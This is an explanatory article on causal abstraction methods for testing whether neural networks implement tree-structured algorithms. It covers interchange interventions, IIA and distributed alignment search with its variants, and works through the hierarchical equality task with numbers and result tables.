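# Causal abstraction tests of whether neural networks implement tree-structured algorithms

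## How can one test whether a network computes the inner steps of a tree-structured algorithm?

Causal abstraction is a mathematical framework for deciding when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a more complicated system. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, use it to check whether a network that solves a task follows the steps a person would write down. Many of the algorithms they test are tree-structured, meaning that they combine inputs into intermediate results, then combine those results in turn until one output remains. The intermediate results are the inner nodes of the tree.

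The usual small example is hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the task is to decide whether (w = x) and (y = z) have the same truth value. The answer is True for (A,A,B,B), where both pairs match, and for (A,B,C,D), where neither does. It is False for (A,B,C,C), where only the second pair matches. Psychologists have long used this task to test relational reasoning because the answer depends on a relation between two relations. The natural tree for the task has two inner nodes, one for the truth value of (w = x) and one for that of (y = z), and the last step compares the two values.

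### Three algorithms with identical answers

A network that solves every hierarchical equality problem may not follow that tree. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares the tree with two alternatives that also solve the task perfectly.

| Algorithm | What it stores along the way | What the final step does |
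|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | whether w = x, and whether y = z | compares the two stored answers |
| Left equality | whether w = x | works out whether y = z and compares that with the stored answer |
| First object | the object w itself | everything else |

The first-object algorithm only carries w forward and does all the computation at the end. It still returns the same answer as the other two algorithms on every input, so correct answers alone can't show which of the three a network implements. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Causal Abstraction*, where they describe behaviour alone as a causal model with just two variables, an input that causes an output, and nothing in between.

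The left-equality algorithm is a weaker hypothesis about a network than the both-equalities algorithm. It is the both-equalities tree without the node for y = z, so its final step uses y and z directly. Any network that computes both equalities therefore also fits the left-equality algorithm. Evidence for the left node alone doesn't show whether the network computes y = z as an inner step.

Researchers commonly look for a stored value inside a network with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal states to predict some quantity, here whether w = x. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) object in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that this finding is purely correlational, and that a probe can succeed on a part of the network that plays no causal role in its behaviour. For example, suppose a unit takes the value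 1 exactly when w = x, but all its outgoing connections have weight zero. A probe on that unit would predict perfectly whether w = x, yet deleting the unit would change none of the network's answers.

Probes have another weakness, which matters particularly for trees. If a layer only passes along copies of w and x, a sufficiently powerful probe can compare the copies itself. The probe can therefore succeed even if the network has not made the comparison at that point.

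Attribution methods score the causal contribution of each part of a network to an answer. They return one number per part, from which one cannot tell which inputs the part combines or what later steps do with the result.

### Algorithms and networks as causal models

To test whether a stored value plays a causal role, one has to change it and observe what happens. Causal models make this idea precise. A causal model is a list of variables, with a rule for each that determines its value from the values of others. Geiger's *Tree-Structured Algorithms as Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* starts with the example of a forest fire, which breaks out when the climate is dry and there is a campfire. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and sets its value directly. If "dry climate" is set to False while the campfire is left burning, the model's recomputed result is no fire. An intervention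 affects only downstream variables, so setting "forest fire" to False would leave the climate and the campfire unchanged.

The both-equalities tree is a causal model with seven variables: four for the inputs, two for the inner nodes and one for the output. On the input (B,B,C,D), the left node is True and the right node is False, so the output is False. If we override the left node with False, the two inner nodes agree and the output changes to True, even though the first two objects are still the same.

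A neural network is also a causal model, but a much larger one. It is a stack of layers, each holding a list of numbers called activations. In a simple feed-forward network, every activation is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, plus a constant, passed through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations are the model's variables, and these calculations are its rules. In most causal science, such as the study of weather, brains or economies, researchers have to infer the rules from partial observation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that researchers can measure and overwrite every variable in a neural network with perfect precision. But a complete list of weights and activations explains nothing to a human reader.

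Geiger, Lu and colleagues proceed in three stages. They write down an algorithm as a hypothesis, search for places in the network that might correspond to its inner nodes, and then intervene on those places to check whether they behave like the nodes. A correspondence between nodes and places is called an alignment. In the simplest case, it assigns a set of neurons to each inner node, for example "the first four units of layer 1 hold the left equality". In trained networks, a node often has no dedicated neurons, and the alignment then uses rotated coordinates of the layer instead of single units.

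### The interchange intervention, step by step

One can intervene on the algorithm by simply writing True into the left node, but nobody knows in advance which of the network's activations would represent True. The interchange intervention, often called activation patching, solves this problem by using the network's activations on a second input, for which the algorithm itself makes the node True. The input that the network is processing is the base input, and the second one is the source input. The procedure is as follows, where L is the chosen location in the network.

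1. Run the network on the source input and record the activations at L.
2. Run the network on the base input as far as the layer that contains L.
3. Overwrite the activations at L with the recorded ones, and leave the rest of that layer as the base input made it.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and read off the answer.
5. Perform the same swap in the algorithm, copying the node's value from the source run into the base run, and compare the two answers.

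Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at location L and then adds z. Normally, the network outputs 6 for the base input (1,2,3) and 15 for the source input (4,5,6). If the hypothesis is right, copying L from the source run into the base run replaces 1 + 2 = 3 with 4 + 5 = 9. The network should then add z = 3 from the base input and output 12.

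An example from hierarchical equality uses the base input (A,B,C,C) and the source input (D,D,E,F). The answer to both is False, because only the right pair matches in the base input and only the left pair matches in the source input. If L holds the left equality, the swap brings in the value True from the source. The right equality of the base input is also True, so the predicted answer is True. If L instead holds the first object, the swap replaces A with D. The network then in effect processes (D,B,C,C), where the left pair still differs, so the predicted answer is False. The swap therefore distinguishes two algorithms that give the same answer on every ordinary input.

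A network built by hand shows what the swap looks like in numbers. Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a programming tutorial, chooses the weights of a small network so that it follows the both-equalities tree. His objects are pairs of numbers, but one number per object is enough to see the mechanism. The first layer then has four units, with the values

$$\max(w-x,0),\quad \max(x-w,0),\quad \max(y-z,0),\quad \max(z-y,0).$$

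The first two units add up to |w − x|, which is zero exactly when w = x, and the other two do the same for y and z. The later layers turn these into a score,

$$s=\big|\,|w-x|-|y-z|\,\big|-(1-\varepsilon)\,\big(|w-x|+|y-z|\big),$$

where ε is one millionth, and the network answers False when s is above zero by more than a minute margin. If both differences are zero, s is zero and the answer is True. If only one of them is zero, the two large terms almost cancel, a tiny positive remainder is left over, and the answer is False. If neither is zero, s is negative for all but extremely lopsided differences, and the answer is True.

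Let A = 0.2, B = 0.5, C = 0.9, D = 0.7, E = 0.1 and F = 0.4. The base input (A,B,C,C) produces the first-layer activations (0, 0.3, 0, 0), so the score s is 0.3ε and the network answers False. The source input (D,D,E,F) produces (0, 0, 0, 0.3), and the network again answers False. Copying the first two activations from the source run into the base run changes the layer to (0, 0, 0, 0) and the score to zero, so the network answers True. This answer matches the left-equality prediction for these two units but not the first-object prediction.

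In the tutorial, Geiger ran 2,048 such tests on the two-number version of the network. Some were on the left node, some on the right, and some on both at once. The network's answer matched the tree's in every test.

### From single swaps to a score

One successful swap proves little, because a yes-or-no answer agrees with the prediction half the time by luck. Researchers therefore repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, which is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Write N(b) for the network's whole run on the base input b, and N with the subscript L ← s for the same run with the activations at L copied from the source input s. Write A for the algorithm and v for its inner node, and let "out" stand for the final answer, True or False. For a collection P of pairs,

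$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{out}\,N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)=\mathrm{out}\,A_{v\leftarrow s}(b)\Big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they do not. If every source input is identical to its base input, the swap changes nothing and the formula gives the network's ordinary accuracy. IIA extends accuracy to situations that no ordinary input creates.

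Geiger, Wu and colleagues balanced their datasets so that True and False came up equally often. Chance-level IIA is therefore 0.5, and a score near that is no evidence for the algorithm. A low IIA counts against only the tested alignment, which is a guess about where the network represents the node. The network may still represent the node elsewhere or in another form.

### Why the choice of pairs matters

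The formula does not specify the collection P, and the choice of P matters a great deal. The first row below shows the pair from the worked example.

| Base | Source | Answer without a swap | Prediction if L holds the left equality | Prediction if L holds the first object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B,C,C) | (D,D,E,F) | False | True | False |
| (A,B,C,C) | (D,E,F,F) | False | False | False |
| (A,B,C,C) | (B,B,E,F) | False | True | True |
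| (A,A,C,C) | (D,D,E,F) | True | True | False |

The pair (A,B,C,C) and (D,E,F,F) cannot show whether a location encodes the left equality, the first object, or nothing the network uses. The first two objects differ in both inputs, so swapping the left equality replaces False with False and leaves the answer False. Swapping the first object gives (D,B,C,C), for which the answer is also False. A location that the rest of the network ignores will pass too, because the answer without a swap is False.

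With (B,B,E,F) as the source, a location that the network ignores fails the test, since both algorithms predict that the output changes to True. But the source's first object is the same as the base input's second object, so this pair cannot show whether a location stores the left equality or the first object.

The two algorithms also differ in the last row, where the first-object algorithm predicts a change and the left-equality algorithm predicts none. Intervening on a location that the network ignores would also produce no change, so such a location would pass as a left-equality node on this row. A useful test set therefore needs pairs like those in both the first and last rows.

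A careless choice of input pairs can inflate IIA. Suppose a researcher draws the four objects in each input, base and source, independently and uniformly from a set of 100. Two objects then match with probability 1%, so the left equality has the same value in both inputs in 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%, of the pairs. In all of those pairs, under the algorithm, the intervention should not change the output. If the network solves the task, a location with no influence on the output would therefore reach an IIA of about 98% when tested as the left-equality node.

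Geiger's tutorial instead draws the network's training inputs so that four patterns are equally common: both pairs match, neither matches, only the left matches, or only the right matches. If base and source inputs both follow this scheme, their left equalities differ half the time, and the ignored location's score falls to 50%. A location that carries the first object also falls to 50% when scored as a left-equality node. Because the objects are fresh and random, swapping in the source's first object almost always makes the left pair unequal, which agrees with the prediction only when the source's left pair is also unequal. If only sources with unequal left pairs are used, the same location scores 100%.

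So a high IIA supports an algorithm only over alternatives that predict different outputs for at least some of the chosen input pairs. This is a reason to report the IIA of alternative algorithms on the same network, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did for all three candidates, and to say how the inputs were sampled.

### What a perfect score would mean

The exact relation behind these tests is constructive abstraction. An alignment assigns each node of the algorithm its own set of neurons, with no overlap between sets, and ignores the remaining neurons. It also supplies a translation, τ, from activations to node values. For inputs and outputs, τ follows from how the network encodes its objects and its answer. For inner nodes, the swaps define τ. The activations an input produces at L stand for the value the algorithm gives the node on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations at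 L but the algorithm gives the node different values on them, this definition fails, and the algorithm does not abstract the network under this alignment.

In words, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network when intervening and translating can trade places. One may intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into the terms of the algorithm. Or one may translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place. As an equation,

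$$\tau\big(N_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big)=A_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input x and every intervention that sets a group of neurons I to values i and has a counterpart in the algorithm. Mathematicians draw the two routes as a diagram and say that the diagram commutes.

The equation covers only interventions that have a counterpart in the algorithm. An interchange intervention writes only activations that some input produces at L. Other activations have no translation, so the equation doesn't specify what the network would do if an engineer wrote them there. The wiring of the network need not resemble a tree, and every unit in a layer may receive connections from all the units below. In the adding network, the activations at L may even correlate with z. As Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain, the hypothesis requires only that information about z plays no part in what L contributes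 to the output.

When there are few enough possible inputs, one can check the equation for every pair of base and source inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues do this for hierarchical equality with three shapes, which has 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs and 81² = 6,561 pairs. They confirm that a hand-built network implements the algorithm exactly. When the objects are arbitrary vectors or English sentences, the possible inputs are unlimited, so researchers have to sample.

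Networks that learned their task from data seldom satisfy the equation in every case, so the theory also has a graded version, called approximate abstraction. It requires three choices: a measure of how well the two sides of the equation agree in each case, a probability distribution over the interventions to test, and a statistic that summarizes the results in one number. IIA is the special case in which agreement is 1 if the final answers match and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average. An IIA of 93% means that the algorithm correctly predicts the network's final answer for 93% of the interventions, weighted by how often they occur in the test set.

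IIA measures only whether the final answer is correct, whereas the equation covers every node. This difference matters little for hierarchical equality, because neither inner node feeds into the other and a mismatch can show up only at the output. In a deeper tree, a network could give the right answer after a swap despite having the wrong value at some intermediate node.

The average also doesn't show which inputs the network fails on. Four patterns for the base input and four for the source give sixteen combinations, and a network that fails on every pair of one combination and on no other still scores 15/16, or about 94%. It would fail by a stricter measure that Beckers and colleagues had earlier proposed, which takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead of the average. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues mention this measure as an alternative. Separate scores for each combination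 would help a researcher who wants to rely on the algorithm for a particular kind of input.

### Swapping both inner nodes at once

A single swap changes one node and leaves the other as the base input set it. But in the both-equalities algorithm, the two nodes store separate answers that together determine the output. To test this, researchers copy the left node from one source input and the right node from another. Under the algorithm, the output should then depend only on the two source inputs.

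Three tests can keep (A,B,C,C) as the base input and copy the left node from (D,D,E,F), the right node from (G,G,H,I), or both. Copying only the left node makes both nodes True, so the predicted output is True. Copying only the right node makes both nodes False, so the predicted output is also True. Copying both makes the left node True and the right node False, so the predicted output is False. A network passes all three tests only if its later layers respond to the combination of the two values.

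Double swaps also reach states that single swaps never create. Suppose a network keeps spare copies of both equalities in neurons that the alignment ignores. It answers True whenever both aligned locations disagree with their spares, and otherwise follows the tree. A single swap can make at most one location disagree, so the network passes every single-swap test. A double swap can make both disagree, but not every double swap does. With (A,B,C,D) as the base input, (E,E,F,G) as the source for the left node and (H,I,J,K) as the source for the right, only the left value changes, and the network passes. If the base is instead (A,A,C,D), and the swaps change the left value from True to False and the right value from False to True, both locations disagree with their spares. The tree predicts False, but the network answers True and fails the test.

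In the double swap on (A,B,C,C), both values change and the tree predicts False, but the network outputs True. If the base and sources follow the four balanced patterns, both values change in a quarter of the double swaps, and the tree predicts False in half of those. The network therefore scores 100% on single swaps and 87.5% on double swaps. For this reason, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used both kinds of swap when they tested the both-equalities algorithm, sometimes swapping one node from one source and sometimes both nodes from two sources.

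## How does distributed alignment search find an inner step spread across many neurons?

The hand-built network for hierarchical equality passed every swap because separate groups of units carried its two inner nodes. Training does not push a network toward this separation. A neuron can carry parts of several intermediate results, each of which can be spread over many neurons. Copying whole neurons then copies parts of different results together, so the test can fail even when the network computes the inner node. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, looks for new coordinates in which the results are separate.

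### Two neurons that share two values

Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network whose only layer has two neurons. Its task is conjunction. Given two truth values p and q, written as 1 for True and 0 for False, it should answer True only when both are True. The algorithm under test has one inner node that stores p and another that stores q. The network computes

$$h_1=\cos 20^\circ\,p-\sin 20^\circ\,q,\qquad h_2=\sin 20^\circ\,p+\cos 20^\circ\,q,\qquad O=h_1+h_2-1.8$$

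and answers True when O is above zero. Its weights turn the point (p, q) through 20 degrees, so the neurons generally hold mixtures of the two values. It still answers all four inputs correctly.

| Input (p, q) | First neuron | Second neuron | Score O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
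| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

We can test whether the first neuron holds p by using (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input. In the algorithm, the swap changes p from 0 to 1, q stays at 1, and the answer becomes True. In the network, the first neuron takes the value 0.60 from the source and the second keeps its value of 0.94. The score is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs False. The swap moved only part of p because the rest is in the second neuron, which has the value 1.28 on the source input.

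Turning the activations back by 20 degrees separates the two values again:

$$y_1=\cos 20^\circ\,h_1+\sin 20^\circ\,h_2=p,\qquad y_2=-\sin 20^\circ\,h_1+\cos 20^\circ\,h_2=q.$$

In these coordinates the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Replacing the base input's first coordinate with the source input's gives (1, 1). Rotating this point back gives neuron activations of 0.60 and 1.28, which produce a score of 0.08 and the answer True, as the algorithm predicts.

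The neuron swap fails on only this one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so its IIA is 15/16, or 94%, though even a location with no influence on the output would score 12/16, or 75%. Swapping the rotated coordinate succeeds on all 16 pairs. The algorithm is therefore an exact abstraction of this network, but no assignment of p and q to single neurons would reveal it.

### The search, step by step

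The correct angle is obvious from the weights in this example, but nobody knows it in a trained network, and a layer with hundreds of neurons has too many directions to try by hand. DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a set of numbers to reduce an error.

1. Write down the algorithm, choose a layer of the trained network, and choose the intervention size k, the number of coordinates assigned to each inner node.
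2. Draw base and source inputs, perform the swap in the algorithm, and record its output as the training label.
3. Run the network on the same inputs up to the chosen layer and multiply each list of activations by a matrix R, which starts as an arbitrary rotation.
4. In the base input's rotated activations, overwrite the k coordinates of the node with those from the source input.
5. Multiply by the inverse of R and let the remaining layers compute their output.
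6. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's output and the label. This error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled answer.
7. Change R slightly to reduce the error, keep the network's weights and the algorithm frozen, and repeat with new pairs.
8. After training, measure IIA on new pairs.

For hierarchical equality, the earlier left-equality swap from (D,D,E,F) into (A,B,C,C) would be one training example, labeled True. The algorithm can label any number of such examples. Geiger, Wu and colleagues generated 640,000 examples for training and 19,200 for testing, and the search took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

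Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula. Let h(b) be the layer's activations on the base input b, and h(s_j) those on the source input for node j. Let P_j keep the coordinates assigned to node j and set all others to zero, and let P_0 keep the coordinates that belong to no swapped node. The distributed interchange intervention replaces h(b) by

$$h^{*}=R^{-1}\Big(P_0\,R\,h(b)+\sum_{j}P_j\,R\,h(s_j)\Big).$$

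If R leaves the coordinates as they are, this is the ordinary swap of whole neurons. The search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(R)=-\sum_{(b,s_1,\dots,s_m)}\log p_{R}\big(a\mid b,s_1,\dots,s_m\big),$$

where a is the algorithm's answer after the swap and p_R is the probability that the network assigns to that answer when its layer holds h*.

The search minimizes cross-entropy because IIA changes only in jumps. In the two-neuron network, every rotation between −23 and −14 degrees passes all the swaps, so IIA stays at 100% within that range and gradient descent has a gradient of zero. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with the angle. If the usual logistic function turns the score O into a probability of True, the network gives True a probability of 43% in the failed neuron swap, for a cross-entropy of 0.83, and 52% in the successful rotated swap, for a cross-entropy of 0.65. Because a range of angles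 passes, a perfect IIA does not identify a unique rotation.

DAS keeps the network's weights frozen, so the layers above the swap have to produce the predicted answer with the weights they already have. If gradient descent could also change the weights, it would train the network to implement the algorithm instead of testing whether it already does. Researchers do use the same objective to train networks in this way.

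### What the researcher fixes and what the search learns

The researcher fixes the algorithm, the layer and the intervention size, and gradient descent learns only the rotation R. In a language model, which holds a separate list of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), the researcher also picks the token position. It doesn't matter which k coordinates go to a node, because R can turn any k perpendicular directions onto the first k coordinates. Gradient descent can settle on a poor rotation, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran each search from three random starting points and reported the best result.

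Distributed alignment search requires the matrix R to be orthogonal, which means that it preserves lengths and angles. R can rotate or reflect the activations but cannot stretch them, and its inverse is its transpose. An n × n orthogonal matrix has n² entries but only n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, because its columns must have length one and be perpendicular to each other.

| Width of the layer | Entries in the matrix | Free parameters |
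|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 | 256 | 120 |
| 768 | 589,824 | 294,528 |

For a single node, only k(n − k) of these parameters affect a swap, because rotating the node's k coordinates among themselves changes nothing, and neither does rotating the remaining n − k coordinates among themselves. That leaves 64 parameters at width n = 16 with k = 8, and 131,072 at n = 768 with k = 256.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied DAS to BERT, a language model with width 768. They trained each rotation on at most 24,000 examples, fewer than its number of adjustable parameters. A search with more parameters than examples could fit its training pairs by chance, so IIA on new pairs is much better evidence than IIA on the training pairs. They rotated the activations of only one token because a rotation matrix for all of BERT's token positions together would have about 15.4 billion entries.

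### What linearity claims about the network

A rotation can only form weighted sums of activations, so DAS with a rotation tests whether a k-dimensional linear subspace of the layer carries the inner node. If it does, replacing the part of the activations in that subspace has the same effect as replacing the node's value, whatever the rest of the layer holds. The subspace must be the same for every input, and different nodes must occupy perpendicular subspaces. The layers before and after may still be non-linear, and the activations that represent True may form any shape within the subspace.

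A small example shows how the claim can be false. Suppose one neuron holds a value a, which is 1 or −1, and a second holds the product a·t, where t is an inner node that is also 1 or −1. Later layers use the signs of both a and t. Take the base activations (1, 1), for which a = 1 and t = 1, and the source activations (−1, 1), for which a = −1 and t = −1. A correct swap of t should keep a = 1 and produce activations with the signs of (1, −1). Swapping along a single direction (u₁, u₂) of length one instead produces

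$$\big(1-2u_1^2,\;1-2u_1u_2\big).$$

The second number is never negative, because 2u₁u₂ is at most u₁² + u₂² = 1. Swapping both coordinates also fails, because it brings in a = −1 from the source. No rotation isolates t, although the network stores and uses it.

A low IIA from DAS may therefore mean only that the network stores the node in a non-linear form. Geiger, Wu and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be rare, because the connections between layers are linear. Non-linear maps could isolate t here, but they might also match algorithms that the network doesn't use. Even with a rotation, DAS can sometimes identify an inner node that plays no part in the network's normal computation.

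### The rotated swap as an ordinary swap

Geiger and his co-authors originally stated the formula for h* as a definition, but Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, derive it from the ordinary interchange intervention. They first use an invertible map to re-express the network's variables, which gives a second causal model with the same behaviour in different coordinates. In the conjunction example, this model's inner variables would be y₁ and y₂. They then perform an ordinary interchange intervention on the second model and translate the result back through the inverse map, which gives the distributed interchange intervention on the original network.

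Abstraction relations can be chained, so if the algorithm is an abstraction of the re-expressed network, it is also an abstraction of the original network, with the map as part of the translation. At least for a given map, rotated swaps are therefore no weaker a test than neuron swaps.

The derivation requires that the map not mix the network's inputs with its other variables, and that the re-expressed model have no causal loops. A rotation within one layer creates no loops because neurons in the same layer don't influence each other. Mixing a neuron with another that it influences can produce a coordinate that depends on itself. The conditions don't require the map to be linear, so choosing rotations over other invertible maps needs a separate justification.

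### Learning the intervention size

The original DAS needs a separate search for each intervention size. For a layer of width 1,024, a thorough search would require training 1,024 rotations, and trying only a few sizes risks missing the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation.

The method places the rotated coordinates in a row and gives each inner node the stretch between two movable boundaries. A whole number of coordinates cannot change smoothly, so the boundaries start out blurred. For node j, with boundaries c_j and c_{j+1}, coordinate i gets the weight

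$$M_{j,i}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{i-c_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_{j+1}-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β controls the blur. The intervention then mixes source and base in proportion to these weights:

$$h^{*}=R^{-1}\Big(\big(1-\textstyle\sum_j M_j\big)\circ R\,h(b)+\sum_j M_j\circ R\,h(s_j)\Big),$$

where ∘ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

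Suppose the boundaries lie at 20 and 40. With β = 5, coordinate 42 lies just outside the stretch but still takes about 40% of its value from the source. This lets gradient descent move the boundary outwards if that would help. With β = 0.5, the share drops to about 2%. Wu and colleagues lower β during training, so the blurred swap gradually becomes sharp. For the final test, they round every weight to 0 or 1.

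They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and layers of width 4,096, so R has 16.8 million entries. In successful runs, each inner node needed only 5 to 10% of the layer, and IIA stayed stable while the stretch shrank. In unsuccessful runs, the stretch shrank to nothing. In a control that used a random rotation in place of the learned one, IIA at one location fell from 0.83 to 0.53, close to chance.

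Boundless DAS still works on one location at a time. Wu and colleagues trained it separately at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and at a range of token positions.

### Finding the location by optimal transport

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, avoid most of these separate searches by comparing many locations at once, without gradient descent. Over a set of input pairs, they record how swaps at each inner node change the algorithm's final answer and how swaps at each candidate location change the network's. They then use optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch, to pair nodes with the locations whose swaps have similar effects.

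A researcher can use the result directly as an intervention, weighting the best-matching locations by the strength of the match, or use it only to choose a layer or time step and then run DAS there. Chang and colleagues compared these options on three tasks. The table gives IIA averaged over the inner nodes they tested. For the second and third tasks, PLOT used alone works with the directions along which the activations vary most instead of single neurons.

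| Task | Method | Mean IIA | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | PLOT alone | 0.993 | 3.9 seconds |
| | DAS at every layer | 0.997 | 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | PLOT alone | 0.936 | 20.4 seconds |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 0.991 | 15.2 seconds |
| | DAS at every time step | 0.991 | 54.7 seconds |
| Multiple choice | PLOT alone | 0.861 | 67.5 minutes |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 0.875 | 25.3 minutes |
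| | DAS at every layer | 0.896 | 510 minutes |

The networks trained on hierarchical equality had three layers of 16 neurons. PLOT matched the two inner equalities to the 48 single neurons, whereas DAS had to train a rotation for each equality at every combination of layer and 16 intervention sizes, 96 in all. Each rotation took only about two seconds to train, so PLOT was 47 times faster mainly because it avoided this sweep.

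The high score without any rotation suggests that weighted groups of neurons can be enough in small networks. But PLOT's direct intervention is looser than a swap, because it adds to each chosen neuron a multiple of the difference between its source and base values, and the researcher tunes that multiple for the best score. The neuron can therefore end up with a value that neither input produces.

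In binary addition, the inner nodes are the carries. The network is recurrent and reads two four-bit numbers one pair of digits at a time. Running DAS only at the time steps that PLOT selected was 3.6 times as fast as running it everywhere, with no loss of accuracy.

On the multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, PLOT followed by DAS was about 20 times as fast as DAS alone, and its average IIA was two percentage points lower. The average combines two nodes, the position of the correct option and the letter that labels it. The letter is the model's final answer, so the position is the better test of an inner step. For the position, PLOT alone reached an IIA of only 0.764, compared with 0.881 for PLOT followed by DAS and 0.922 for DAS at every layer. PLOT's main use in larger models is therefore to narrow down where to run DAS.

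### Training without an executable algorithm

All these methods take their predicted outcomes from an algorithm that a computer can run. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA uses only the algorithm's final answer after a swap. They therefore require only a list of possible answers, one for each value of the node, and a rule for how a swap should change the answer. The expected answer comes from the frozen model.

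In one example, the base question has options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second option is correct. In the source question, the fourth option is correct. If a subspace encodes the position of the correct option, copying its values from the source run into the base run should make the model choose A, the fourth label of the base question. The training target is the model's own probability for each of the four positions on the source question. The intervention is the same as in DAS, but the search learns only the directions of the subspace, not a full rotation.

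On tasks from MIB, a public benchmark for interpretability methods, the new method's results are close to those of DAS. For the position of the correct option, its IIA at the best layer was 92% in Gemma-2-2B, against 93% for DAS, and both methods reached 91% in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For the carry in addition, the new method scored 46% against 35% for DAS in Gemma, and 64% against 65% in Llama. The published DAS results came from fewer training steps and a smaller set of pairs. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same data and training budget, they performed about equally well.

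They also measured how much the algorithm's labels contribute. IIA at one layer of Gemma was 91.4% with hand-picked pairs and correct labels for 108 base questions, and 90.8% with random pairs from 383 questions and the model's own answers as targets. Where the model makes mistakes, its own answers are the better target, because an interchange intervention is meant to transfer the state the model was actually in, and a correct label misdescribes that state. Among 111 science-question pairs where Gemma had answered the source question wrongly, it repeated that answer after the swap in 85.9% of pairs when the subspace was found using its own answers, and in 72.1% when it was found using the correct ones.

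How much work the approach saves depends on the node. Muratore and Mathis note that for the carry, writing the list of answers already requires solving the addition. Hierarchical equality has a similar problem. If the base input is (A,B,C,C) and the researcher copies the left equality from (D,D,E,F), the tree predicts True. If the researcher copies it from (D,E,F,F) instead, the tree predicts False. The correct answer to all three inputs is False, so a rule that uses only the answers to the base and source inputs can't give both predictions. The researcher would also have to supply the left equality of each source input, which means running that step of the algorithm after all.

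## Does a network trained on hierarchical equality compute the two inner equalities?

In 1983 the psychologist David Premack suggested that judging a relation between relations might be a form of symbolic abstraction that requires language. Hierarchical equality was one of his test cases. In 1997 Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported that chimpanzees without language training could pass such a task if they had first learned to judge whether two objects were the same.

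The psychologist Gary Marcus argued around 2000 that standard neural networks cannot learn even simple equality in a way that carries over to new objects. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) trace the earlier failures to how researchers had coded the objects. If each object has its own input unit, the unit for an unseen object stays at zero throughout training, so its outgoing weights keep their random starting values and the network's response to that object is arbitrary. Representing objects as random vectors avoids this problem because every object uses every input unit.

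With random vectors, networks learned to judge whether two objects were the same after somewhat more than 1,000 examples, and they did so almost perfectly on objects they hadn't seen in training. For hierarchical equality, a network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples, and one with two hidden layers needed a little over 20,000. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues had added the second layer because they suspected that a single layer was too shallow to compute the two equalities and then compare them.

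They also built a network that follows the tree by design, applying the same weights to each pair and then to the two results. After training only on single pairs, it scored above chance on hierarchical equality, and it came close to perfect within 2,000 further examples. So the tree makes the task much easier to learn. This result doesn't show whether an ordinary network, without the tree built in, learns to compute the same steps.

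### The experiment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained ordinary networks with three ReLU layers on 1.92 million examples. Each layer is as wide as the four object vectors combined, so an object is four numbers at width 16 and eight at width 32. The networks made no errors, even on objects that were not in the training data. The researchers then ran DAS at every layer for the three algorithms introduced earlier. The table gives IIA for each layer, with network width and intervention size at the top of each column.

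| Algorithm | Layer | Width 16, size 1 | Width 16, size 2 | Width 16, size 8 | Width 32, size 2 | Width 32, size 4 | Width 32, size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| | 2 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Left equality | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
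| | 2 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First object | 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| | 2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | 3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

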